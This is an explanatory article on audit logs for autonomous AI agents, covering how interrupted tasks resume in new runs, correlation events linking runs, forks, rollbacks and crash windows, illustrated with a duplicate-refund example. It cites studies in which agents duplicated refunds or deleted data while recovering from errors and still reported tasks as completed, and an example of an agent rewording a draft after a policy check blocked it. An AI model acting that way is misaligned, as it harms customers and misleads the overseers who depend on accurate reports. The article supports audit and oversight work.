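# Audit logs for autonomous AI agents: linking a resumed task to the run before it

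## What is an audit log of an AI agent, and what is a correlation event?

An audit log of an AI agent is a record of the agent's actions, kept as evidence for a party other than the one that acted, such as a customer, an internal investigator or a court. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and takes actions through software tools, with little or no human approval for each action. Agents edit code, send email, issue refunds and delete files, and one task can take them hours or days. Tasks are often interrupted because a process crashes, someone closes their laptop, or the model runs out of room for text. The task then resumes in a new run, sometimes with its own log. A correlation event is the log record that links the new run to the earlier one. Without it, a reader may have several logs and no sure way to join them into one account.

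### How an agent works, and why it stops

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The code around the model, called the harness, builds the prompt, runs the tools and stores the state of the work. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model.

The model and harness work in a loop. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) summarizes it as asking the model what to do, running the tool, feeding the result back and repeating. Suppose a developer wants a fix for a failing test. The harness sends the model her request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to run the test. The harness runs it, adds the error message to the text so far and sends everything back. The model's next reply is a request for a file, and the loop continues until the model produces an answer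 with no tool request. Some steps have side effects, which are changes outside the agent, such as a payment or a deleted file. These side effects are usually why someone opens the log later.

The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It receives only the text that the harness sends, which must fit into the context window, the most a model can take in at once. Long tasks overflow this window, and the harness can then replace older parts of the text with a shorter summary (compaction) or start again with an empty window. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes an Anthropic post on the second case, in which "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

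Other interruptions start outside the model. Many agents work inside a container, an isolated software environment that an operator can create and discard at will. The harness often runs in the same container as the files it works on. Anthropic writes that in this design, "when the container dies, the run dies with it".

### Task, run and session

A task is the work that a person or system asked for. A run is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's execution. A session is one or more runs that a tool records under one identifier in one log.

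Suppose a developer asks Claude Code on Monday afternoon to move a billing program to a new payments library. She exits when the agent is halfway through, and on Tuesday morning she wants the rest done. The task is the same, but it will involve at least two runs. The number of sessions depends on what she types when she returns.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, as of October 2026, describes several ways she can continue. The plain resume command reopens Monday's session, and a new process adds its messages to the stored conversation under the same identifier. If she adds the option to fork, Claude Code copies the conversation into a session with a new identifier and leaves Monday's unchanged. She can also open a new session and explain the job again. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, that session starts with a fresh context window and none of the earlier conversation.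 The only links between Monday's work and Tuesday's may then be the half-changed files and her own memory.

A shared session identifier alone doesn't show which run a message came from. If she resumes Monday's session in two terminal windows without forking, the session contains Monday's run and two simultaneous new ones, and messages from both windows interleave in one file.

Vendors do not use these words consistently. Anthropic's post on its hosted agent service equates each run with a session, then a few lines later describes sessions that pause and resume. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, *Codex CLI features*, describes reopening an earlier "thread". Anyone comparing logs from two products has to check first what each identifier covers.

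### Four kinds of record

An agent can produce a debugging log, a transcript, a distributed trace and an audit log of the same work. Much of their content overlaps, but they differ in who reads them and what those readers need to verify.

Programmers write debugging logs to help themselves and their colleagues find faults. The team can shorten the messages or delete the file after a week without anyone objecting.

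A transcript is the stored sequence of the model's messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. The harness uses it most often, reloading it to continue the conversation, so it has to be complete enough for that purpose. Claude Code writes transcripts as plain text files on the user's own machine. Anthropic warns that the format changes between versions, and the files are deleted automatically after a retention period unless the user deletes them sooner. This is reasonable for resuming recent work, but a transcript is weak evidence because the person whose agent did the work can edit the file.

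Distributed traces were developed for large web services, where one click can set off work in dozens of programs. OpenTelemetry's *Overview*, part of the specification of a widely used open standard, defines a distributed trace as a set of events that a single logical operation triggers across the components of an application. A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation with its start time, end time and the identifier of its parent span. All spans in a trace share a random 16-byte trace identifier. Engineers read traces to see which path a request took and where it slowed down or failed. A sample of requests is often enough for that purpose, and the format includes a flag that marks whether a trace is in the sample. A sample is not enough for an investigator looking into one particular payment, because it may leave that payment out.

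An audit log has to be credible to someone who did not witness the events and may not trust the operator. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, define an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who owned, approved or waived them. They imagine a bank whose mortgage chatbot has steered a customer to an unsuitable product. The bank's reviewers need to know which version of the model was live that day, which prompt templates it used and who had approved them. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Developers' tracking tools record much of the technical information but often omit who approved a change and why.

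That framework follows the life of a model, from training through deployment to monitoring. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the framework has no event types for what an agent does while it works, such as calling tools, retrying, or handing work to another agent. It also has none for restarting after an interruption.

Audit logs usually sit in append-only storage, which accepts new records and blocks changes to old ones. Bookkeepers have long followed the same practice, correcting a wrong entry by adding a second one so that later readers see both. The storage software or its access permissions enforce the rule, so the protection depends on how well someone controls the administrators who could switch it off. Nian and colleagues put append-only storage at level 1 on an integrity scale from 0 to 3. They rank it below hash chains, in which each record holds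 a short fingerprint of the one before, and below digital signatures.

The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* is built around an append-only log. The harness writes each event to a session log outside its own process. Compaction can shorten what the model sees, but the log keeps the original messages. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log by its session identifier and continues from the last event. Customers can still delete a session and its history, so although "append-only" rules out edits inside a log, it does not guarantee that the log will exist when an auditor asks for it.

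### The correlation event

The term "correlation event" has no settled definition in agent logging. Here it means a record that identifies an earlier run, called the predecessor, and specifies whether a later run continues, forks from or replaces it. The later run's harness is best placed to write this record, since a run that crashed could not have logged what would follow it.

A correlation identifier is a simpler thing, a label that all records of one task share. In the billing example, a log with both might begin like this:

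```
run-7f2   started   task=billing-41
run-a90   started   task=billing-41   continues=run-7f2
run-c15   started   task=billing-41   forks_from=run-7f2
```

The label "billing-41" is the correlation identifier, and the second and third lines are correlation events. Without the last column, the label would still group the three runs, but their history would be ambiguous. Run c15 might have started from the state that 7f2 left or from the state that a90 left, and in the second case it inherited everything a90 had done. If every run after the first has exactly one predecessor, *n* runs with a shared label have (*n* − 1)! possible histories when the clocks are right, and more when they are wrong. With correct clocks, three runs have 2 possible histories, four have 6 and ten have 362,880.

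Event-driven software, in which programs work by sending each other messages, has used this pair of ideas for years under slightly different names. *Message Correlation*, AxonIQ's documentation for a toolkit for such systems, defines a correlation ID as the identifier of the message that started the whole workflow, and a causation ID as the identifier of the message that directly caused the current one. If command A triggers event B, B triggers command C, and C triggers event D, then B, C and D all carry A's identifier as their correlation ID, while D's causation ID is C's identifier. Replying to Suits (2016) in *About correlation ids*, a thread in a programmers' discussion group, the software architect Greg Young explained that whoever responds to a message copies its correlation ID and uses its message ID as the new message's causation ID.

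In that vocabulary, a correlation event acts as a causation ID for whole runs, so its name is a little unfortunate. The term "correlation identifier" has also changed meaning. In the older pattern that Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Correlation Identifier* describes, it matches one reply to one request. The thread that Suits began also raises the problem of the developer on Tuesday morning. Its last contributor asked whether, when a process has to wait for input from a user, the new input should carry the old correlation ID or start another topic, but nobody answered him.

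OpenTelemetry's closest equivalent is the span link. A parent identifier connects spans within one trace, but some work starts long after the request that led to it, at an unpredictable time, and gets its own trace. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* recommends linking the last span of the first trace to the first span of the second in such cases, which fits a resumed run well. However, links are optional, and the standard has no built-in way to mark whether the later trace continues, forks from or replaces the earlier one, so each developer would have to add that. W3C PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for describing where data came from, has one relation for a thing derived from another, such as a revised file from its draft, and a separate one for an activity that used something an earlier activity produced. The second is closer to a run that starts from an earlier run's saved state.

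Investigators have reason to want such links in the log from the start, because matching up the logs of different programs typically relies on "timestamps and guesswork", as Olegård (2025) puts it in *When is logging sufficient?*, a talk on digital forensics. In his example, program A sends three messages to program B, which forwards each of them to program C. The messages overtake one another on the way, so pairing the entries from top to bottom produces wrong matches. He proposes that every log entry carry its own identifier and that of at least one predecessor. In his test on a web server, this raised processor and memory use by less than 1 per cent and made the log files 2.5 times as large, with deliberately long identifiers. A correlation event needs one record per run instead of an extra field in every entry, so it should add far less overhead.

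### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a system achieves it when an auditor can tell whether it followed policy and, if not, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to determine this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from the evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. Their thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

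This is nearly true by their definitions, since they count a system as accountable only if an auditor can reach a verdict from its record. Ojewale and colleagues define accountability more broadly. They also require identifiable actors, somebody with the standing to question them, and the possibility of consequences, none of which a log can supply. The narrower claim still matters in practice, because auditability depends on decisions that engineers make before anything goes wrong, and nobody can later add a field that the harness never wrote.

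International guidance also covers auditability. The International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which brought researchers, companies and government bodies to Singapore in May 2026, led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards. The accompanying guidance says developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans that an agent rejected. Where several agents share the work, whoever operates the layer that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the trail coherent.

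An example from Nian and colleagues shows why a list of actions may not be enough. An agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both steps but omits a first draft that a policy check blocked, a second attempt with altered wording, and a human approval. An auditor who sees only the two logged steps cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or tried to get around it.

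An interruption can produce the same gap even when every run logs everything it does. Suppose company policy requires a person's approval before any refund. A manager approves one on Monday, the agent's process crashes, and a new run issues the refund on Tuesday under a new session identifier. Tuesday's log contains a refund and no approval. Nian and colleagues allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or there isn't enough information in the record to decide. With Tuesday's log alone, the auditor can reach only the third result, even though the approval is in Monday's log.

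## What goes wrong when a resumed task is not linked to the run before it?

The logs of two runs can each show an agent doing only what a person approved, even when together they record a breach. Suppose a manager approves 40 refunds, one for each order from 101 to 140. The agent's first run pays 25 and crashes. The operator's software then starts a second run under a new session identifier, with the original instruction but none of the history. The second run pays all 40, including the 25 already paid.

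```
session=s-31  09:00  started  instruction="refund orders 101-140"  approved_by=manager-4
session=s-31  09:01  refund   order=101  paid
              ...    23 more refunds, orders 102-124
session=s-31  09:13  refund   order=125  paid

session=s-58  09:40  started  instruction="refund orders 101-140"
session=s-58  09:41  refund   order=101  paid
              ...    38 more refunds, orders 102-139
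session=s-58  10:01  refund   order=140  paid
```

An auditor who checks either log alone against the manager's approval finds nothing wrong. The first log contains 25 approved refunds and then stops. The second contains 40 refunds, all on the approved list. Together they contain 65 payments for 40 orders, so 25 are duplicates.

A correlation event adds one record to the second log:

```
session=s-31  09:00  started  instruction="refund orders 101-140"  approved_by=manager-4
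session=s-31  09:01  refund   order=101  paid
              ...    23 more refunds, orders 102-124
session=s-31  09:13  refund   order=125  paid

session=s-58  09:40  started  instruction="refund orders 101-140"
session=s-58  09:40  resumed  continues=s-31  after_record=26
session=s-58  09:41  refund   order=101  paid
              ...    38 more refunds, orders 102-139
session=s-58  10:01  refund   order=140  paid
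```

The auditor can now check the whole task against the approval and see that the breach begins at 09:41, when order 101 gets its second refund. The event linking the two runs doesn't stop the payments by itself. But a harness that has the information to write that event can also find the earlier run's log and read it before letting the new run pay anyone.

The auditor could instead search the payment company's records for orders that appear twice. That would work here because every refund carries an order number, but it works less well on messier tasks. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. In the cases they examined, a block of the agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent rewrote the block and carried on. Of the 143 cases they could judge, 30 ended in lasting harm.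 About two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The others deleted user data or made a wrong change for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product. A search for repeated calls found 75 per cent of the duplications but only 41 per cent of all harm.

### What two unlinked logs leave open

Suppose the auditor has found the double payments and wants to know how they happened. The second log contains no approval. The manager's approval in the first log may extend to the second run, but only for 15 payments, since the first run used the other 25. Or somebody else may have authorised a second batch. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic replay" for the general failure, in which one approval leads to more actions than the person authorised.

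The second log also leaves out the reason for the run. Its opening line would be the same whether the system restarted automatically after the crash, a scheduled job started the run, or a manager clicked the button again because nothing seemed to be happening. The company would fix each of these differently and want to talk to different people.

The first run's log ends at order 125, but the run may have sent the refund for order 126 just before it crashed, too late to record the result. Even a correlation event can't show whether it did. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents on simulated services, including billing and email, where some requests timed out. A timeout looks the same to the agent whether the action failed, succeeded or is still in progress. When a quick check could reveal the outcome, the leading models almost always checked, and they duplicated the action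 in only 0.5 per cent of episodes. When the first request was still in transit, they found nothing, tried again, and produced a duplicate in 56 per cent. Agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the episodes in which they had duplicated something, so "finished" at the end of the second log would be weak evidence that no refund had been sent twice.

Li proposes using an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the receiving service ignore a repeat. Offering keys on every action cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. Keys based on the order number would have prevented all 25 duplicate refunds, whatever the logs contained. But a second run that knows nothing of the first and invents its own keys could still duplicate the first run's actions.

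Finally, the auditor can't tell whether the two logs show one agent or two. Session s-58 might be the first agent restarted, a separate agent with the same instruction, or a helper that the first agent launched before it crashed. Some log formats cover only the last possibility. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), for example, defines an optional parent session field for sessions started by another session. A crashed run does not start its successor, so the field would stay empty in the refund example.

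### Guessing the link from time, user or folder

Without a recorded link, an investigator can try to infer one. In the refund example, the second run has the same instruction as the first and starts 27 minutes after it stops. That evidence would fit either a resumed task or a second, legitimate batch of refunds.

Without a link, the most common clue that two runs belong to the same task is the time between them. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million search requests, did not group requests into sessions by time alone, because agents can send them quickly and in parallel. It also compared the meaning of the queries, and it started a new session after any gap of more than ten minutes, instead of the 30 usually allowed for human searchers. A limit like that suits bursts of searching, but it would separate the developer's billing work on Monday afternoon from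 its continuation on Tuesday morning.

User accounts don't help much in matching a resumed task to its earlier run, since one person can run several agents at once and a company may run all its agents under a single service account. Folders have a similar weakness, because one folder can hold several sessions. According to Anthropic, when a developer asks Claude Code to continue, it reopens the most recent session in the current directory. The developer can see immediately if that is the wrong conversation, but an investigator who applies the same rule to old logs can't check the match that way.

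Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, ran into this problem while turning real development work into test tasks for agents. In their records, each saved version of the code points to every agent session open in the workspace at that moment, including some that had nothing to do with the code, such as a side question in another terminal. A single session also did not always cover a whole task, since about 14 per cent of the tasks they reconstructed spanned more than one.

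Combining clues should work better, though it is hard to know by how much. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that joins an agent's transcript to the records of a gateway, a program that passes the agent's requests to model providers. The prototype treats two records as the same request if their times are close and their model names and token counts match. This is easier than linking two runs because both records describe the same event. Even so, Hou and colleagues had not measured the error rate, which they think must be done before anything built on the joined records can be trusted.

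The clues used to match a transcript to a gateway record can mislead. Over 93 days, 6,684 of 6,775 requests ran under subscription accounts, which produce no gateway record, so a missing match usually meant that no record existed. In a separate test of 60 requests, the gateway sent all of them to a different company's model from the one named in the transcript. Matching on the name of the model that answered would have missed all 60.

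Process mining, a field that reconstructs business procedures from event logs, has studied this "correlation problem" for years. Bayomie, Di Ciccio and Mendling (2022), in *Event-Case Correlation for Process Mining using Probabilistic Optimization*, removed the case identifiers from logs and had a program try to restore them. On simulated logs, the share of cases it recovered exactly fell by around 19 per cent as the number of cases rose from 100 to 1,000, and by a similar amount as more cases overlapped in time. On a real log of loan applications, giving the program ten rules, such as one that the requested amount stays the same throughout a case, raised exact recovery by around 46 per cent.

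But the program also needs a model of how the process normally runs. An investigator will rarely have one for an agent, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, whereas loan offices follow a fairly fixed procedure.

### How many histories fit the same logs?

The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of runs. Suppose an investigator knows the order in which five runs started but has no links between them. Any of the runs might be the start of a new task.

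We first assume that each run continues at most one earlier run and has at most one successor. Every task is then a chain of runs ordered by start time. The investigator only has to decide which runs belong together, so the number of histories is the number of ways to divide five runs into groups, which we call *B*(5).

To count them, look at the fifth run. It may share its task with none of the other four runs, or with one, two, three or all of them, and there are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 ways to choose its companions. The runs left over can then form groups among themselves in any way:

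*B*(5) = 1·*B*(4) + 4·*B*(3) + 6·*B*(2) + 4·*B*(1) + 1·*B*(0)

The same rule, starting from *B*(0) = 1, gives *B*(1) = 1, *B*(2) = 2, *B*(3) = 5 and *B*(4) = 15. So *B*(5) = 15 + 20 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 52.

If runs may fork, meaning that two or more can continue the same predecessor, each run is either a fresh start or a continuation of any earlier run. The first run therefore has one option, the second has two, the third has three, and so on, which gives 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 possible histories for five runs. Three runs have 5 possible histories without forking and 6 with it, and the extra history is the one in which runs 2 and 3 both continue run 1. Ten runs have 115,975 without forking and 3,628,800 with it.

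Most of these histories are implausible, and an investigator will quickly discard many of them. Correlation events remove the need to guess, but only if the harness also records when a run starts a new task. Otherwise, a run without a correlation event could be either a new task or a continuation whose event is missing.

### Missed links and false links

One way guessing can go wrong is by missing a link, which splits one task into two. In the refund example, the auditor therefore sees two tasks that each look in order, and no duplicates.

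A false link merges two tasks into one. If the second run had belonged to another manager, who had approved a goodwill payment to the same 40 customers, an auditor who joined the logs would report 25 duplicate refunds that never happened. A false link can also hide a breach. If nobody had approved the second run, joining it to the first would make it look as though the first manager had approved it.

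One false link can do a lot of damage because it joins all the runs already linked to either side. If one task has three runs and another has two, a single wrong link between them records both as one five-run task. Loosening the matching rule, for example by allowing a longer gap between runs, produces more true links but also more false ones.

Lu and colleagues dealt with false links by having a language model read each transcript alongside the code changes. The model kept a session only if it could cite particular messages or edits that had led to those changes. The researchers then regrouped the work, splitting tasks that only an irrelevant session had joined. On a set of company projects, the developers who had written the code endorsed over 94 per cent of the reconstructed tasks they checked. However, the method also discards any group of changes for which it can't confirm a session.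 That is acceptable when building a set of test tasks, but an auditor can't drop a payment because its origin is unclear.

### Declared links, inferred links and how to grade them

The software records a declared link when the new run starts, whereas somebody works out an inferred link later from other evidence. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for session*, a draft standard for applications with human users, provides for a declared link. When a session continues an earlier one, its opening event should include the earlier session's identifier. That event also marks the earlier session as ended, so it is poorly suited to a fork, where the original may continue.

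Investigators will often have to mix the two kinds, and their readers need to know which is which. Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project, has a scheme for this. Its *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) introduced AI Sessionizer, an early-stage tool that assembles Claude Code's scattered local files into one view of a conversation. Its *Unified Conversation Model* gives every join between two records one of six grades. The refund cases in the table are invented.

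| Grade | Meaning | Possible refund case |
|---|---|---|
| exact_unique | An identifier matches exactly one candidate | s-58 names s-31, and only one run used s-31 |
| exact_ambiguous | An identifier matches several candidates | s-58 names s-31, but two runs had s-31 open at once |
| strong_inference | No identifier, but a well-founded structural argument | The first prompt in s-58 contains all the messages from s-31 |
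| weak_inference | The link is only plausible | Same account, 27 minutes apart |
| unresolved | No usable evidence | Only s-58 survives, and it names no predecessor |
| conflict | Sources disagree | s-58 names s-31, but the restart program's log names s-29 |

The second row shows why a correlation event should name a run and not just a session. When the match is ambiguous, the tool must leave it unresolved rather than pick a candidate. Apache SkyWalking's *Glossary* adds that when records conflict, a later record that agrees with one of them must not overwrite the conflict.

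The rules are even stricter about what counts as one conversation. The application or the component that reads the agent's records must supply the conversation's identity. The tool may not infer it from a person, an account, closeness in time or a session identifier. A tool that follows these rules should keep the two unlinked refund logs separate, so it will miss some real links in order to avoid false ones.

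Most readers would need only three labels. First-grade links are observed, third- and fourth-grade links are inferred, and the rest are unresolved. An auditor could then report a breach as a finding if it rests on observed links, and as a suspicion if it needs an inferred link. If the answer depends on an unresolved link, the auditor has to report that the record is insufficient. But the grades come without error rates, so nobody knows how often a "strong" inference is wrong, and an identifier can match perfectly even if a faulty harness wrote it.

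### Is one lasting task identifier enough?

A simpler remedy would be to give each task one identifier and copy it into every run. In the refund example, the auditor would then find both logs together and count 65 payments. If tasks always ran as simple chains, an identifier on each of the five runs and correct start times would leave one possible history instead of 52. Many tasks are that simple, and for them this remedy is enough.

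Forks are harder because five runs under one label still have 4!, or 24, possible histories by the formula given earlier. Forks also make it easy to miscount. A fork in Claude Code copies the conversation but not the files, as Anthropic notes, so the new log repeats entries for actions that happened only once. Suppose the second refund run had been a fork that worked correctly. Its log would contain copies of the first 25 refund entries, followed by 15 new ones. The two logs would again hold 65 refund entries under one label, but this time the company would have paid only 40 refunds. The auditor needs to know about the fork, or at least be able to recognise the copied entries.

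A label doesn't show whether a retry continues the earlier run or replaces it. If the operator meant the second run to replace the first, somebody should have reversed the first 25 payments, but if the operator meant it to continue the first, it should have started at order 126.

A label may also cover separate tasks. Temporal's *Workflow Id and Run Id*, documentation for a system that runs long-lived programs, describes a lasting workflow identifier, typically something like an order number. Temporal allows only one open run under that identifier at a time, but by default another run can reuse it once the first has closed, and all runs of a recurring job share it. Next month's refunds could therefore carry the same identifier as a retry of this month's. Temporal also gives each run its own identifier and keeps a separate field for the first run in a chain.

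If the second run follows a rollback, the auditor needs to know which checkpoint it started from as well as which run came before it. Suppose the harness saved a checkpoint after the tenth refund, and the second run started from there after the crash. Its restored state would show 30 refunds remaining, and it would pay them all, making 55 payments in total, 15 of them duplicates. The auditor couldn't explain that total without knowing the checkpoint. Approvals can be affected too, and *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found five agent runtimes in which one approval takes effect twice after a rollback.

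Some designs record both a shared label and a link to earlier work. A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that in the A2A protocol, which lets agents exchange tasks, a follow-up request uses the same context identifier as the original task and can also name that task. Continuum's *Long Running Workflows*, documentation for a programming library, describes a chain of runs that all carry the same correlation identifier, with each later run also recording the identifier of the run immediately before it. A run that hands over in an orderly way also identifies its successor in its final result, but a crashed run can't. If the new run's correlation event is missing too, an investigator can at least use the shared identifier to find all the task's logs.

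## How do agents stop and resume, and what is lost in between?

An agent's state sits in several places, and most ways of resuming restore only part of it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes the text the model is working from, the stored history of the session, the files and services the agent acts on, and a longer-term memory that carries information between tasks. Whenever the harness moves information between these, some can be lost. For example, a summary can leave out an instruction, or a rollback can restore the conversation but not the files.

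When the developer returns to her half-finished billing program on Tuesday, she finds the same files whichever way she continues, but what the model receives depends on the method. The table compares six methods, with examples from Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and AG2, an open-source framework for building agents.

| How the work continues | What the model receives | What the log holds | Does it name the earlier run? |
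|---|---|---|---|
| Reopening the same session | The stored conversation, or the latest summary and whatever followed it | Old and new messages under one identifier | No, both runs share the identifier |
| New session from a summary or results | Whatever the application puts in the first prompt | Two separate logs | Only if the application adds the link |
| Fork | A copy of the conversation up to the fork | The original log, unchanged, and a new one | Yes in Codex |
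| Rollback to an earlier point | The conversation without the dropped turns | In Codex, the dropped turns and a marker | No, the identifier stays the same |
| Replay of recorded events | The events that the calling program supplies | In AG2, the supplied events, which can overwrite the old history | Only if the program adds the link |
| Compaction within a run | A summary, often with some recent messages | In Claude Code, the original messages, a boundary record and the summary | The run is the same |

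### Reopening the same session

Like Claude Code, Codex normally adds to the existing session when someone resumes it. A client program reopens a stored conversation, or thread, by its identifier, and later turns go into the same thread, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, the documentation of its programming interface as of April 2026. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*, an independent guide from the same month, describes the session file as a compressed log of messages, tool calls and approval decisions, with one event per line. On resume, Codex replays the file to rebuild the conversation, then keeps writing to it. Codex also has an ephemeral mode for automated jobs, which writes no session file.

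Codex, like Claude Code, uses the same identifier for the original and resumed runs, so the identifier doesn't distinguish them. Reopening a Codex thread also doesn't change its "last updated" time until a new turn starts.

OpenAI has since worked on recording the links between sessions directly. cassirer-openai (2026), in *[rollout_trace] Trace sessions and multi-agent edges*, described a change to Codex, merged in April, that adds trace events for reconstructing how resumed sessions, spawned agents and the messages between them relate. Wherever possible, the software should derive these relationships from saved session data rather than the running program's memory. This is sensible because a crash wipes that memory.

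The trace is a debugging aid, however. In the notes to related changes, cassirer-openai wrote that a failure to write the trace should not interrupt the user's work, and that the command for reading traces should remain a tool for developers. An auditor who finds no link in such a trace can't conclude that there was no earlier run, because the recording may have failed.

Settings carry over less reliably than the conversation. In Claude Code, the permission mode determines which actions need a person's approval. If the developer reopens Monday's session from the command line by its identifier, Claude Code normally restores Monday's mode. If she picks the session from a list at launch, it normally starts in the mode a new session would have. If she switches to it from inside another session, it normally takes on the other session's mode. Anthropic also notes that some launch options, including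 access to extra directories, are lost unless she sets them again.

OpenAI's *Command line options* explains that when she resumes a Codex session, she can choose a different model or a different sandbox, which is the set of limits on the files and network connections the agent can reach. Monday's and Tuesday's runs may therefore share a session identifier but have worked under different rules.

### Starting a new session

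To continue a Claude Code session on another machine, a developer can copy the session file or connect both machines to shared storage. Anthropic also suggests starting a new session instead. The application collects the results it needs, such as decisions and file changes, and puts them in the first prompt. Anthropic says this is often more robust than moving transcripts between machines.

Starting a new session from a short list of results is probably a more robust way to finish the work, since the list is easy to move and load. But the model then has only the application's account of the earlier run. The new log contains that account but doesn't refer to the old session unless the developer included its identifier.

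A new log file can also contain an easily missed link to an earlier session. *How Claude Code Session Continuation Works* (Claude, 2026) reported that 62 of one user's 825 Claude Code session files continued an earlier session. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model wrote the guide for a developer who was building a tool to turn session files into a daily journal. Each continuation file had a new identifier in its filename but began with records copied from the old session, which still had the old identifier. The first new record listed the last old record as its parent.

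No dedicated field identified the earlier session. The most reliable way to detect a resumed session was to compare the identifier in the filename with the first one inside the file. Without that test, a program reading the files would count the copied records twice or treat the last file as the whole conversation. The developer and the model found the problem when a session seemed to contain 10 messages but its summary mentioned 20 hours of work.

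That was in February 2026. A plain resume now adds to the original session, and the log format changes between versions, so a rule that finds the links in one month's files may miss them in another's. An investigator with old files needs to know which version of the software wrote them.

A recorded link between runs is of little use if people don't see it. tatoalo (2026), in *fix(tasks): refresh active cloud run on task open*, described a fault in the desktop app for PostHog's coding agent. After a failed cloud run resumed as a new run, the app could keep showing the failed one until the user restarted the app, so a person supervising the agent could have missed the work in progress. The fix makes the app fetch the task's current details every time someone opens the task.

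### Forks, rollbacks and replays

A fork in Codex, as in Claude Code, copies the conversation under a new identifier. According to *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle*, the new thread also stores the original's identifier in a field called "forked_from_id". *OpenAI Codex 中文教程*, a Chinese version of OpenAI's documentation, also describes a field that returns this identifier when it is available. The field is close to a correlation event, but it covers only forks. A user can fork from any earlier message, so an investigator also has to compare the two histories to find where they diverge.

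Claude Code's branch command prints both identifiers for the user. But a fork doesn't copy the files, so one branch can change files that the other relies on, and the other's conversation will contain no explanation of the change.

A rollback discards part of the conversation so that the agent can try again. Codex drops the last few turns from the model's context and writes a rollback marker to the log. The abandoned turns stay in the file, where an investigator can read what the agent tried. When Codex resumes the thread, it applies the marker, so the model doesn't receive those turns. Anyone reading the file has to apply the marker too, or they will think the model still had information that the rollback removed.

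Rolling back the conversation doesn't undo the agent's changes to files. Claude Code has a separate checkpoint feature for reverting those. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which checkpoints of files and processes restored an agent's local state, which rewinding the chat alone had failed to do. But no checkpoint can undo a sent email or a payment.

AG2's *Resuming* describes a more flexible method, in which the developer's program supplies a list of past events. AG2 uses all but the last as the conversation so far, and the last one triggers the next call to the model. That trigger can be a new message from the user or the result of a tool call that finished while the agent was stopped. In the second case, AG2 passes the result to the model without running the tool again.

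The method gives the developer exact control over what the model receives, but it can destroy the old log. If the program resumes into an existing event stream, AG2 replaces the stream's history with the supplied list, and if the stream is in permanent storage, the stored copy is overwritten too. AG2 advises developers who want to keep the original to resume under a new stream identifier. Their program then has to record how the two histories are related.

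An agent may be unable to resume from a log that leaves out fields, because some model providers attach data to each event and require it back on replay. Google's Gemini 3 models, for example, attach a signature to each tool call and reject a replayed call without it. A record of only the tool's name, arguments and result may therefore be enough for an auditor but not for resuming the agent.

### The crash window

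However a task resumes, an action may have been under way when the agent stopped. The crash window is the time between sending a request and saving its result. Suppose the harness handles each action in five steps:

1. It writes down the action it is about to take.
2. It sends the request to the outside service.
3. The service carries out the action.
4. The service replies.
5. The harness writes down the result.

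Many simple logs include only step 5. If the process crashes between steps 2 and 5, such a log looks the same as if the agent had never begun the action. If the log also includes step 1, it ends in an intent with no result. This still doesn't show whether the action happened, because a crash between steps 1 and 2 leaves the same record. But the next run and any later investigator can see which action to check. In the refund example, they would have known to check order 126.

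The intent has to reach permanent storage before the request goes out, or the crash can erase the intent as well.

An intent with no result in the log can mean that the agent crashed or that it stopped in an orderly way. AG2's documentation gives an example of the second, a tool call that is waiting for a long job or a person's approval. Both leave the same gap in the log, so a reader needs some other sign to tell them apart.

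When Claude Code resumes a session, it doesn't automatically rerun a tool that was still running when the previous process ended. If a background command ended with that process, the resumed transcript includes a note that it didn't finish, which the model receives with the user's next prompt. The model can still request the action again, and the unfinished command may have already made some of its changes.

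Xu and colleagues built a ledger that records intent first and also handles the retry. It tracks each approved action through three states: issued, prepared and committed. The ledger marks the action as prepared before the harness contacts the outside service, and as committed when the service returns a receipt. If the harness crashes in between, the next run finds the prepared entry and sends the request again with the same idempotency key. The formula for the key is

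*k* = *H*(*ν* ∥ *j* ∥ tool)

where *H* is a hash function, *ν* identifies the approval's record in the ledger, *j* numbers the permitted use of that approval, and ∥ means joining the values together. Nothing in the formula depends on the run. A resumed agent therefore can't invent a new key, which was the weakness of keys that the agent chooses itself.

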